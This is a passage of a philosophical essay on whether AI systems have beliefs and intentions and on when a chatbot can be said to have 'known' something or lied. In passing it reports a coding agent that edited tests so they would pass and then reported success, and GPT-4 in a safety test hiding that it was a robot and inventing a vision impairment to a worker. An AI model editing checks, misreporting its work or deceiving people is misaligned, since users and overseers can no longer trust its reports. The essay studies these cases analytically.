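In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List gives a more general argument that we have good reasons to view many AI systems as intentional agents, which pursue goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. He uses Dennett's intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as a definition of it. Physicists' success in explaining falling objects by gravity is evidence that gravity exists, but that success isn't what gravity is. Similarly, if we need to mention a system's goals to explain what it does, that is evidence that it really has them.

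List, like other defenders of machine minds, answers the objection that such a system is only running an algorithm by arguing that a higher-level description can also be correct. His account of control shows how a goal could matter at that level. His intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes the difference to whether he raises his arm, because he wouldn't raise it without that intention and would raise it with it in similar circumstances. For the coding agent, we could ask whether it would leave the tests alone if it didn't have the goal of getting them to pass, and whether it would edit them again in a slightly different project if it had that goal.

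Freire and colleagues object to arguments of this kind, maintaining that claims about artificial intentionality need support beyond the fact that a system can be described in intentional terms. List could reply that he requires a good explanation, not just intentional wording. But people may need to talk about a coding agent's goals mainly because they can't yet follow what happens inside it. His evidence would be stronger if goals still gave the better explanation once researchers understood the network well, just as voters' preferences still help explain elections however much we learn about neurons.

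Even if List is right, he hasn't shown that AI systems have intentions in Bratman's sense. An agent that chose afresh at every step could have beliefs, desires, alternatives and control over its actions, which is all List requires for free will. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) also sets a higher standard for moral responsibility, which requires an agent that can endorse, revise and answer for its actions.

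### Whether a chatbot means to tell anyone anything

When the coding agent reported that all tests now passed, it may or may not have intended to tell the user something. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed this kind of *communicative intention* in 1957. On his account, a speaker intends the hearer to believe something, and to believe it partly because she recognises that the speaker wants her to.

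Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that score well with a *reward model*, a program that estimates which texts human raters would prefer. Nothing guarantees that the reward model will consistently favour texts that express any particular proposition. The ratings also reflect what many raters liked, not what the current user believes. Finally, Stone and Stojnić use Bratman's idea of commitment to argue that a system that chooses whatever scores highest needn't be committed to any outcome.

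Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to support their claim that a chatbot's output is meaningless. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They claim that a language model encodes "bat" in the same way in both cases, so the encoding could not determine which one the model means.

That is true only of the first step of processing. Later layers take in the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" will normally be different in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. This supplies a difference that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say is missing, though it doesn't show that the model intends to refer to an animal. Stone and Stojnić's point about rewards is also inconclusive. The first CoinRun agent learned to do something other than what it was meant to learn, so we can't infer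 a system's aims from its rewards. A chatbot trained to please raters may or may not have learned to keep track of what its user believes.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a possible example of intention from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In the private reasoning that testers had asked it to write, GPT-4 wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The paper describes this as a limited analogue of a communicative intention, but calls it an anecdote that needs more controlled study.

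One could study the coding agent's report in a similar way. Suppose the user answers, "Great, so the delivery charges are correct now." We would expect an agent that meant to inform her to correct her, and one that meant to mislead her to let the mistake stand. If the agent's reaction changes when she words the same misunderstanding differently, the report was probably just a customary way to finish a job.

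Stone and Stojnić think that a chatbot's sentences have meaning whether or not the chatbot has intentions. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text intended for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say she followed his instructions, although he never intended to give her any. Likewise, the user can complain that "All tests now pass" was misleading without first showing that the agent meant to mislead her.

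## One standard or several: the arguments compared

The user who read "All tests now pass" can call the message misleading without settling anything about the agent's mind. But she may well also say that the agent knew the tests were right. A researcher trying to predict how the agent will handle its next job might say the same, as might a philosopher asking whether it has a mind. The researcher's evidence can support the user's accusation if all three mean the same thing by "knew", but otherwise it may be irrelevant to her.

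### Four positions

On the *single-test view*, one condition defines belief, and anyone who ascribes a belief should check for it, whatever their purpose. The word "triangle" works like this, since a carpenter and a mathematician both count the sides. If believing is standing in a certain relation to a stored representation, then a user who has no idea what her calendar assistant stores shouldn't say that it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday.

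According to the *shared-state view*, belief is a single state, but people can rely on different evidence for it. A woman may use a home test to learn that she is pregnant, and her doctor may use a scan, but both methods detect the same condition.

On the *sliding-threshold view*, believing is a matter of degree, and the speaker's purpose determines how much is enough. Similarly, a table can be flat enough for dinner plates but not nearly flat enough for a laser experiment.

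Defenders of the *several-concepts view* hold that one word covers different concepts. Botanists count a tomato as a fruit because it develops from a flower and contains seeds. Cooks who call it a vegetable because of its taste and what they serve it with aren't making a mistake about botany.

Someone who says that belief needs "several standards" could hold any of these views except the first. The shared-state view allows several evidential standards but only one constitutive standard. The other two views are pluralist about what counts as believing.

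### Different questions and different evidence

One argument for several standards is that people who interpret, predict or naturalise belief ask different questions, and a criterion should fit the question it helps to answer. The criteria that fit these questions give different results when applied to real systems, so on this argument no single criterion is enough.

The questions differ, but they could still be about the same thing. A baker asking whether milk is warm enough for yeast and a parent asking whether it is cool enough for a baby are both asking about its temperature.

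The claim that a criterion should fit its question is plausible for evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that a chatbot had a certain belief, and suppose that wrongly ascribing the belief costs $r$ times as much as wrongly withholding it. Ascribing it has an expected cost of $r(1-p)$, and withholding it has an expected cost of $p$. It is better to ascribe the belief when

$$p > \frac{r}{r+1}.$$

For a user correcting a date, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, so she needs a probability above 50 per cent. For a customer accusing a company's chatbot of lying, $r$ might be 19, which requires a probability above 95 per cent. If the probability is 80 per cent, the user should say that the chatbot had the belief and the customer shouldn't, even though they mean the same thing by it. Similarly, a man can be acquitted of a killing and then lose a civil case over the same death because the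 civil court requires less proof, even though "he killed her" means the same in both courts.

Different evidence therefore doesn't imply different concepts. To infer different concepts, we would have to assume that what belief *is* depends on what the speaker wants to know, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to establish.

The point about evidence counts against the single-test view. Nobody inspects a friend's stored representations before saying what she thinks, so if belief consists in having such representations, we would have to give up nearly all ordinary talk about what people think. The view is defensible only if it is combined with a theory that defines belief by observable behavior.

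### Verdicts on six cases

The remaining premise is that different criteria give different verdicts. The table compares six cases, most of them discussed earlier. In the role-play case, the character is Darwin, who asserts that a luminiferous aether carries light.

| Case | Everyday interpretation | Scientific prediction | Naturalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: "the room is too cold" | Acceptable, usually as a figure of speech | No, since a description of the switch predicts it as well | Disputed: McCarthy said yes, and many others say no |
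| Lookup-table machine: whatever it says in conversation | Yes, at least until the user learns how it works | Yes | Disputed: yes if being interpretable is enough, no if the inner process matters |
| Language model: Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Disputed: some theories require experience or aims of one's own |
| Language model: waffles are better than eggs | No, because its answer keeps changing | No | No on dispositional theories, but a representationalist would want to look inside |
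| Nursing robot: the pills are in the drawer (somebody has moved them) | Yes | Yes | Disputed, for the same reasons as Paris |
| Role-played character: the aether exists | Yes, of the character | Yes, for what it will say while the role lasts | Disputed: the believer might be the character, the instance or nothing at all |

The verdict on waffles is for ChatGPT 4.5, and a newer model might have a steadier opinion.

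Everyday interpretation and scientific prediction lead to much the same verdicts. They differ only mildly over the thermostat, because few people who say that it "thinks" the room is cold would insist on it. Most of the disputes are about naturalisation, between philosophers who share a purpose. If differences of purpose explained the differences in verdict, we would expect philosophers to agree with one another and disagree with everybody else. Millière and Buckner trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which better explains why philosophers who share a purpose still disagree.

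Some apparent conflicts also disappear when we specify what we are ascribing. Suppose a researcher says that a language model represents Paris, and a critic says that it believes nothing. Both might be right, because representing something isn't enough for believing it, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out.

In other cases, the disagreement is about what has the belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument, based on the philosopher Grace Helton's work, that a system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong counter-evidence. A network's weights are fixed while people use it, so in that sense it no longer learns, but an instance can take in new evidence during a conversation and change its answer. Helton's condition might therefore allow language models to have occurrent beliefs, those active at a given time, but no dispositional ones.

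To find out whether a disagreement about belief involves more than one concept, we can imagine giving both speakers all the facts. If they would then agree, they only had different evidence. If they would still disagree, we can compare how they rank cases. People with different thresholds for "flat" still rank tables in the same order. A cook and a botanist rank fruits differently, since only the cook would consider rhubarb more of a fruit than a tomato.

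Intention is a better example of lasting disagreement than belief. In the case of the plane bombed for the insurance money, a psychologist explaining the bomber's plan and a lawyer assigning blame could agree on every fact but disagree about whether he intended the deaths. Neither would need to correct the other. They could be using one concept, with a lower threshold for blame, or two concepts.

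A similar example for belief would be a case where two criteria rank the same candidates in opposite orders. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined *Weather Watchers*, creatures that have thoughts and feelings about the weather but can't do anything. A lookup-table machine is a better believer than a Weather Watcher if the criterion is predicting conduct, but a worse one if the criterion is experience. But a researcher who studies behaviour probably wouldn't conclude that a completely paralysed woman has no beliefs. He would say that his method can't detect them, which means he treats conduct as evidence of belief. The shared-state view can easily accommodate that.

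### Curry's two kinds of belief

In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) argues more thoroughly for two concepts of belief. He separates *attitudes of belief*, which people ascribe to one another in everyday life, from *cognitive states of belief*, which some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of a mind.

Curry uses colour as his model. Every surface reflects a certain percentage of the light at each wavelength, and some philosophers identify an object's colour with this profile. However, two surfaces with different profiles can look exactly alike, and one surface can look different to different viewers. Crocuses that look purple to us probably look yellowish to bees. In a photograph of a striped dress that spread online in the 2010s, about 60 per cent of people see white and gold stripes and about 30 per cent blue and black. Curry concludes that the colours we see depend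 on a relation between objects and perceivers. A physicist can still use the word "colour" for the reflectance profile, as long as nobody confuses it with the colours we see.

Curry argues that people to whom we would ascribe the same belief can have inner states that differ in the same two ways, in content and in what they lead to. In a café, Mo the barista pours a French roast into a mug for Delia, who warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is very hot. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo represents the type of roast and the coffee's exact temperature, while Roger calls any drinking vessel a mug and may infer that every cup in the café is dangerous.

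Curry's example of the opposite case is a version of Dennett's story about Ella in which Brown and Jones both know everything about how she is disposed to act, think and feel. Brown takes people at their word, so he interprets her as believing she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made such a belief impossible and interprets her as confused about what she believes. The two predict people's behavior equally well. Unlike Dennett, Curry holds that Ella really believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones, though he says readers can accept his distinction without accepting this claim.

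The café example is weaker than it looks, because believing could be one state that different inner workings can produce. A sundial and a quartz watch work in entirely different ways, yet both are clocks in the same sense. Curry replies that somebody has to say which dispositions make up the state. Delia's disposition to blow on her coffee is part of believing that it is hot, but her disposition to sneeze when she puts the mug beside some daisies isn't. He argues that what groups these dispositions into a belief is the model of a believer that people use to interpret Delia, not anything in Delia herself.

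Posłajko objected that dispositions could be enough for belief without any interpreters. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) responds by comparing belief with nutrition. If there were nothing to eat it, a peach would contain the same chemicals, but there would be no reason to call some of them nutrients. The comparison shows that our interests affect where we draw the boundaries, but Curry also maintains that there would be no beliefs without interpreters, which it doesn't clearly show. Mountains existed before people did, even though people decided how high a hill must be to count as one.

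In the case of a calendar assistant, the distinction is between the attitude of belief that a user ascribes to it and the cognitive state that a researcher looks for in its activations. Curry holds that there would still be attitudes of belief even if scientists stopped positing cognitive states of belief. He thinks the distinction would probably hold even if cognitive states also depended on interpretation, in their case by scientists, because scientists classify a state by what it does inside the system, while ordinary speakers classify an attitude by what it does for the people around the believer.

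Curry's distinction doesn't separate interpretation, prediction and naturalisation from one another. Smolin and Wilder are scientists, but they infer degrees of belief from a model's answers and take no position on whether belief requires a particular inner state. Their estimates are more like a user's ascription than a probe's reading. They also suggest that behavioural studies can specify what researchers should look for inside a network, which would be odd if the two kinds of researcher were studying unrelated things. Curry allows that attitudes may closely track cognitive states. His argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that the two are identical, but it defeats the shared-state view only if there really are cases like Ella's, in which all the facts leave two interpretations equally good.

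### Quasi-belief

Chalmers separates the concepts by introducing a new term. A system *quasi-believes* something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term, so people can use the term without accepting interpretationism.

The term "quasi-belief" lets people postpone an argument about minds. If one engineer says that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday and another objects that programs can't think, they can agree that it quasi-believes this and fix the calendar, without agreeing that it lacks a real belief. In a 2026 lecture abstract, Chalmers called language models "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open whether they are more than that. Saying that they have *only* quasi-beliefs is a further claim that needs its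 own argument.

Chalmers says that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that such an undemanding notion misses what is interesting about language models. ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, could quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet talking to a modern chatbot seems different in kind. Congdon thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a language model has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

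He also objects that a prompt telling a model to act as a villain can immediately reverse its quasi-beliefs. He takes this to mean that we were describing a prediction that depends heavily on context, and that it might be better to say such systems "predict" and "steer" than that they believe and desire.

The complaint that quasi-belief is too easy to attribute is fair if the term is meant to explain what is special about a chatbot. It is less damaging if the term only serves to postpone a dispute, because a term for that purpose should apply widely. The villain example depends on the scheme of interpretation. A sensible scheme would treat the villain's lines as a performance, as we do with an actor, and would look at what else the system does. If a one-sentence prompt also reversed how the system booked rooms and wrote code, an observer would have to ascribe different quasi-beliefs before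 and after it, and the new ones would help predict the system's behavior only until the next such prompt.

The term "quasi-belief" is useful, but that doesn't show that "belief" is ambiguous. Even a supporter of the single-test view can use the term for systems she hasn't tested yet, so it is compatible with all four positions. Its advantage is that researchers can use it to record only what has been established. A researcher who writes that a model quasi-believed its answer was false tells readers not to assume anything more.

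### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's belief\* also doesn't require experience, but it does require the stable pattern of answers and inferences that he looked for in his manganese and waffles examples. For the nursing robot, this pattern would include planning its round on the assumption that the pills are in the drawer, and concluding that it needn't bring more from the pharmacy.

Schwitzgebel says it is useful to ask whether such a robot "knows" where the pills are, because a robot that does will go straight to the drawer, while one that doesn't will have to search. He calls robots that behave like believers paradigm cases of belief\*, but they would be in-between cases of belief as he now uses the word, because they may have no experiences.

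His conditions are deliberately vague. He expects no sharp line between what a language model believes\* and what it merely answers inconsistently about, and recommends ascribing a belief\* when the ascription is "good enough, in the relevant respects, for the purposes at hand". The threshold is therefore much lower for a visitor who wants to know which room the robot will enter next than for a hospital that leaves the robot alone with the medicines. Schwitzgebel thus combines two of the four positions by separating the concepts of belief and belief\* and letting the threshold for belief\* vary with the speaker's purpose.

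He expects people to drop the asterisk, because it is hard to pronounce, and just say that a delivery robot believes the pavement is closed. After a while this will no longer sound like a stretched use of "believes", and it will seem like a philosopher's quibble to ask whether the robot *really* believes it. People who still care about consciousness in machines will use other words to discuss it.

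As a forecast about speech, this is quite likely. People already say that a laptop has a "memory" without qualifying the word. But they don't expect the laptop to feel nostalgic, so they have extended the word without extending everything they associate with human memory. Dropping the asterisk could similarly leave two concepts under one word, and listeners would have to work out from context which one a speaker meant. This ambiguity is harmless with laptops because their limits are obvious, but it would be riskier with a robot that talks like a nurse.

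### Trina, Jordan and the word they share

Schwitzgebel also argues against multiplying concepts. In his example, Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, whose inner architecture is different, only "schmelieves" it. The word for what they share is "lululieve". It would be the only safe word for a new acquaintance whose inner architecture we knew nothing about, and the most useful of the three for most purposes. He concludes that lululieving is what we meant by "believing" all along, or what we should have meant.

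The argument depends on why we care about beliefs. How a friend's mind stores her opinion of dungarees does not affect what we should buy her, so there would be no benefit in splitting the everyday word "belief" into several senses based on inner architecture. A single architectural test for belief would also exclude Jordan for no reason that matters to his friends.

Some people have reason to care about architecture, though. A drug that relieved Trina's delusions might do nothing for Jordan's, so their doctor would want to keep both narrower words. Similarly, jewellers find it useful to call two different minerals jade, but geologists still need the separate names jadeite and nephrite.

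Curry's distinction survives the argument for the same reason. An attitude of belief is roughly what Schwitzgebel calls lululieving, and cognitive states of belief are for scientists studying how a particular kind of mind works. Schwitzgebel thinks the everyday idea of belief contains conflicting strands, which philosophers can make precise in different ways and on practical grounds. So the example of Trina and Jordan is evidence against several concepts *in everyday use*, where the shared-state and sliding-threshold views do better, but it doesn't rule out separate concepts for specialists.

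### From "it knew" to "it lied"

A more serious difficulty for the several-concepts view is that people carry ascriptions from one activity to another. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer that she has 60. Researchers find that they can predict the chatbot's answers and decisions very well by ascribing to it a belief that the limit is 30 days. The customer's lawyer reads their report and argues that the chatbot knew the limit and lied.

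If "knew" expresses one concept in the report and another in the lawyer's argument, his inference fails because the word has changed meaning. Yet inferences of this kind are common and often good. The police may use a man's diary to predict where he will be on Friday, and a prosecutor may later use it to show what he knew. AI safety research also depends on such inferences because, as Smolin and Wilder note, deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone. This is a reason to think that prediction and accusation use the same concept of knowledge.

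A defender of several concepts can reply that an inference from one concept to another doesn't need a shared concept if something connects them. A bathroom scale responds to force, while the right dose of a drug may depend on a patient's mass. Doctors can infer mass from the scale's reading because gravity is nearly the same everywhere they weigh people. On the Moon, the same scale would lead them to give far too little of the drug. The lawyer needs a similar *bridging condition*, a rule for when a belief established for prediction also counts as knowledge for the purpose of accusing someone.

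One suitable condition is the following:

Suppose that ascribing the belief that *p* to a system predicts what it does, but the system states the opposite. We may say that it knew *p* when it made the statement if three conditions hold. First, *p* is true and the system had good grounds for believing it. Second, the statement came from the same instance, in the same role, as the behavior that the belief predicts. Third, ascribing the belief still predicts what the system does in that situation, apart from what it says about *p*.

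The requirement of good grounds excludes lucky guesses. Training the chatbot on the shop's returns policy isn't enough. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and others in which training a model on documents about an invented fact didn't always make the model believe it, especially if the fact was implausible.

The same instance and role are required because the researchers may have tested the chatbot in its normal role, while the customer had asked it to write a story about a generous shop. The last requirement deals with prompts that change what a system believes. It excludes what the system says about *p*, because a chatbot keeping up a lie would repeat the lie. Smith and colleagues observe that a system that only converses can't be caught in the act as a person can, because everything it does is something it says.

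Actions are better evidence when the system can take them. Suppose the chatbot also sets the date when the shop's software will start refusing the customer's return. If it promises her 60 days but sets the refusal for day 31, the belief that the limit is 30 days has survived the change of context. If it chooses day 61, it was probably mistaken when it spoke to her. Smith and colleagues describe a similar approach in research on models that have learned to conceal a belief about the user's gender. The belief still affects how those models behave, so researchers don't have to depend on the models' statements about it.

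The belief must also be as specific as the accusation. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a man arrives at his office without his keycard and says he left it at home. His belief explains why he waits for somebody to let him in, but it doesn't settle whether he believes the card is on the bed or in his coat pocket, and there may be no fact about which he believes. If his employer accuses him of knowing exactly where it was, correctly predicting that he would wait doesn't support her accusation. Similarly, if the researchers have shown only that the chatbot believed the limit was under 60 days, the lawyer can't claim that it knew the limit was 30.

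Even when the condition holds, it supports only the claim that the chatbot knew. To show that the chatbot lied, the lawyer also needs evidence that it presented the statement as true and not as part of a performance. To show strategic deception, he needs evidence that it was trying to give the customer a false belief, for instance that it would have said something else if it had expected her to check the policy. Blame requires still more evidence, and in this case the blame may belong to the shop. If the law requires a conscious mind for knowledge, evidence about conduct cannot satisfy the condition, and the lawyer would need another way to establish knowledge.

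The positions interpret this bridge differently. On the shared-state view, the additional requirements are further evidence for the belief the researchers had already ascribed, plus whatever turns a belief into knowledge. On the sliding-threshold view, they raise the threshold from what is enough for a forecast to what is enough for an accusation. On the several-concepts view, they connect two different properties, and somebody has to establish that connection. For humans, long experience has shown that people who act on a belief in one setting usually still hold it in the next. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, whose beliefs are much more sensitive to context. The several-concepts view can therefore survive the problem of transfer, but its proponents must state the bridge and test it for the system in question. The same test is advisable on the other two views, because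 sharing a concept doesn't guarantee that a belief lasts from one conversation to another.
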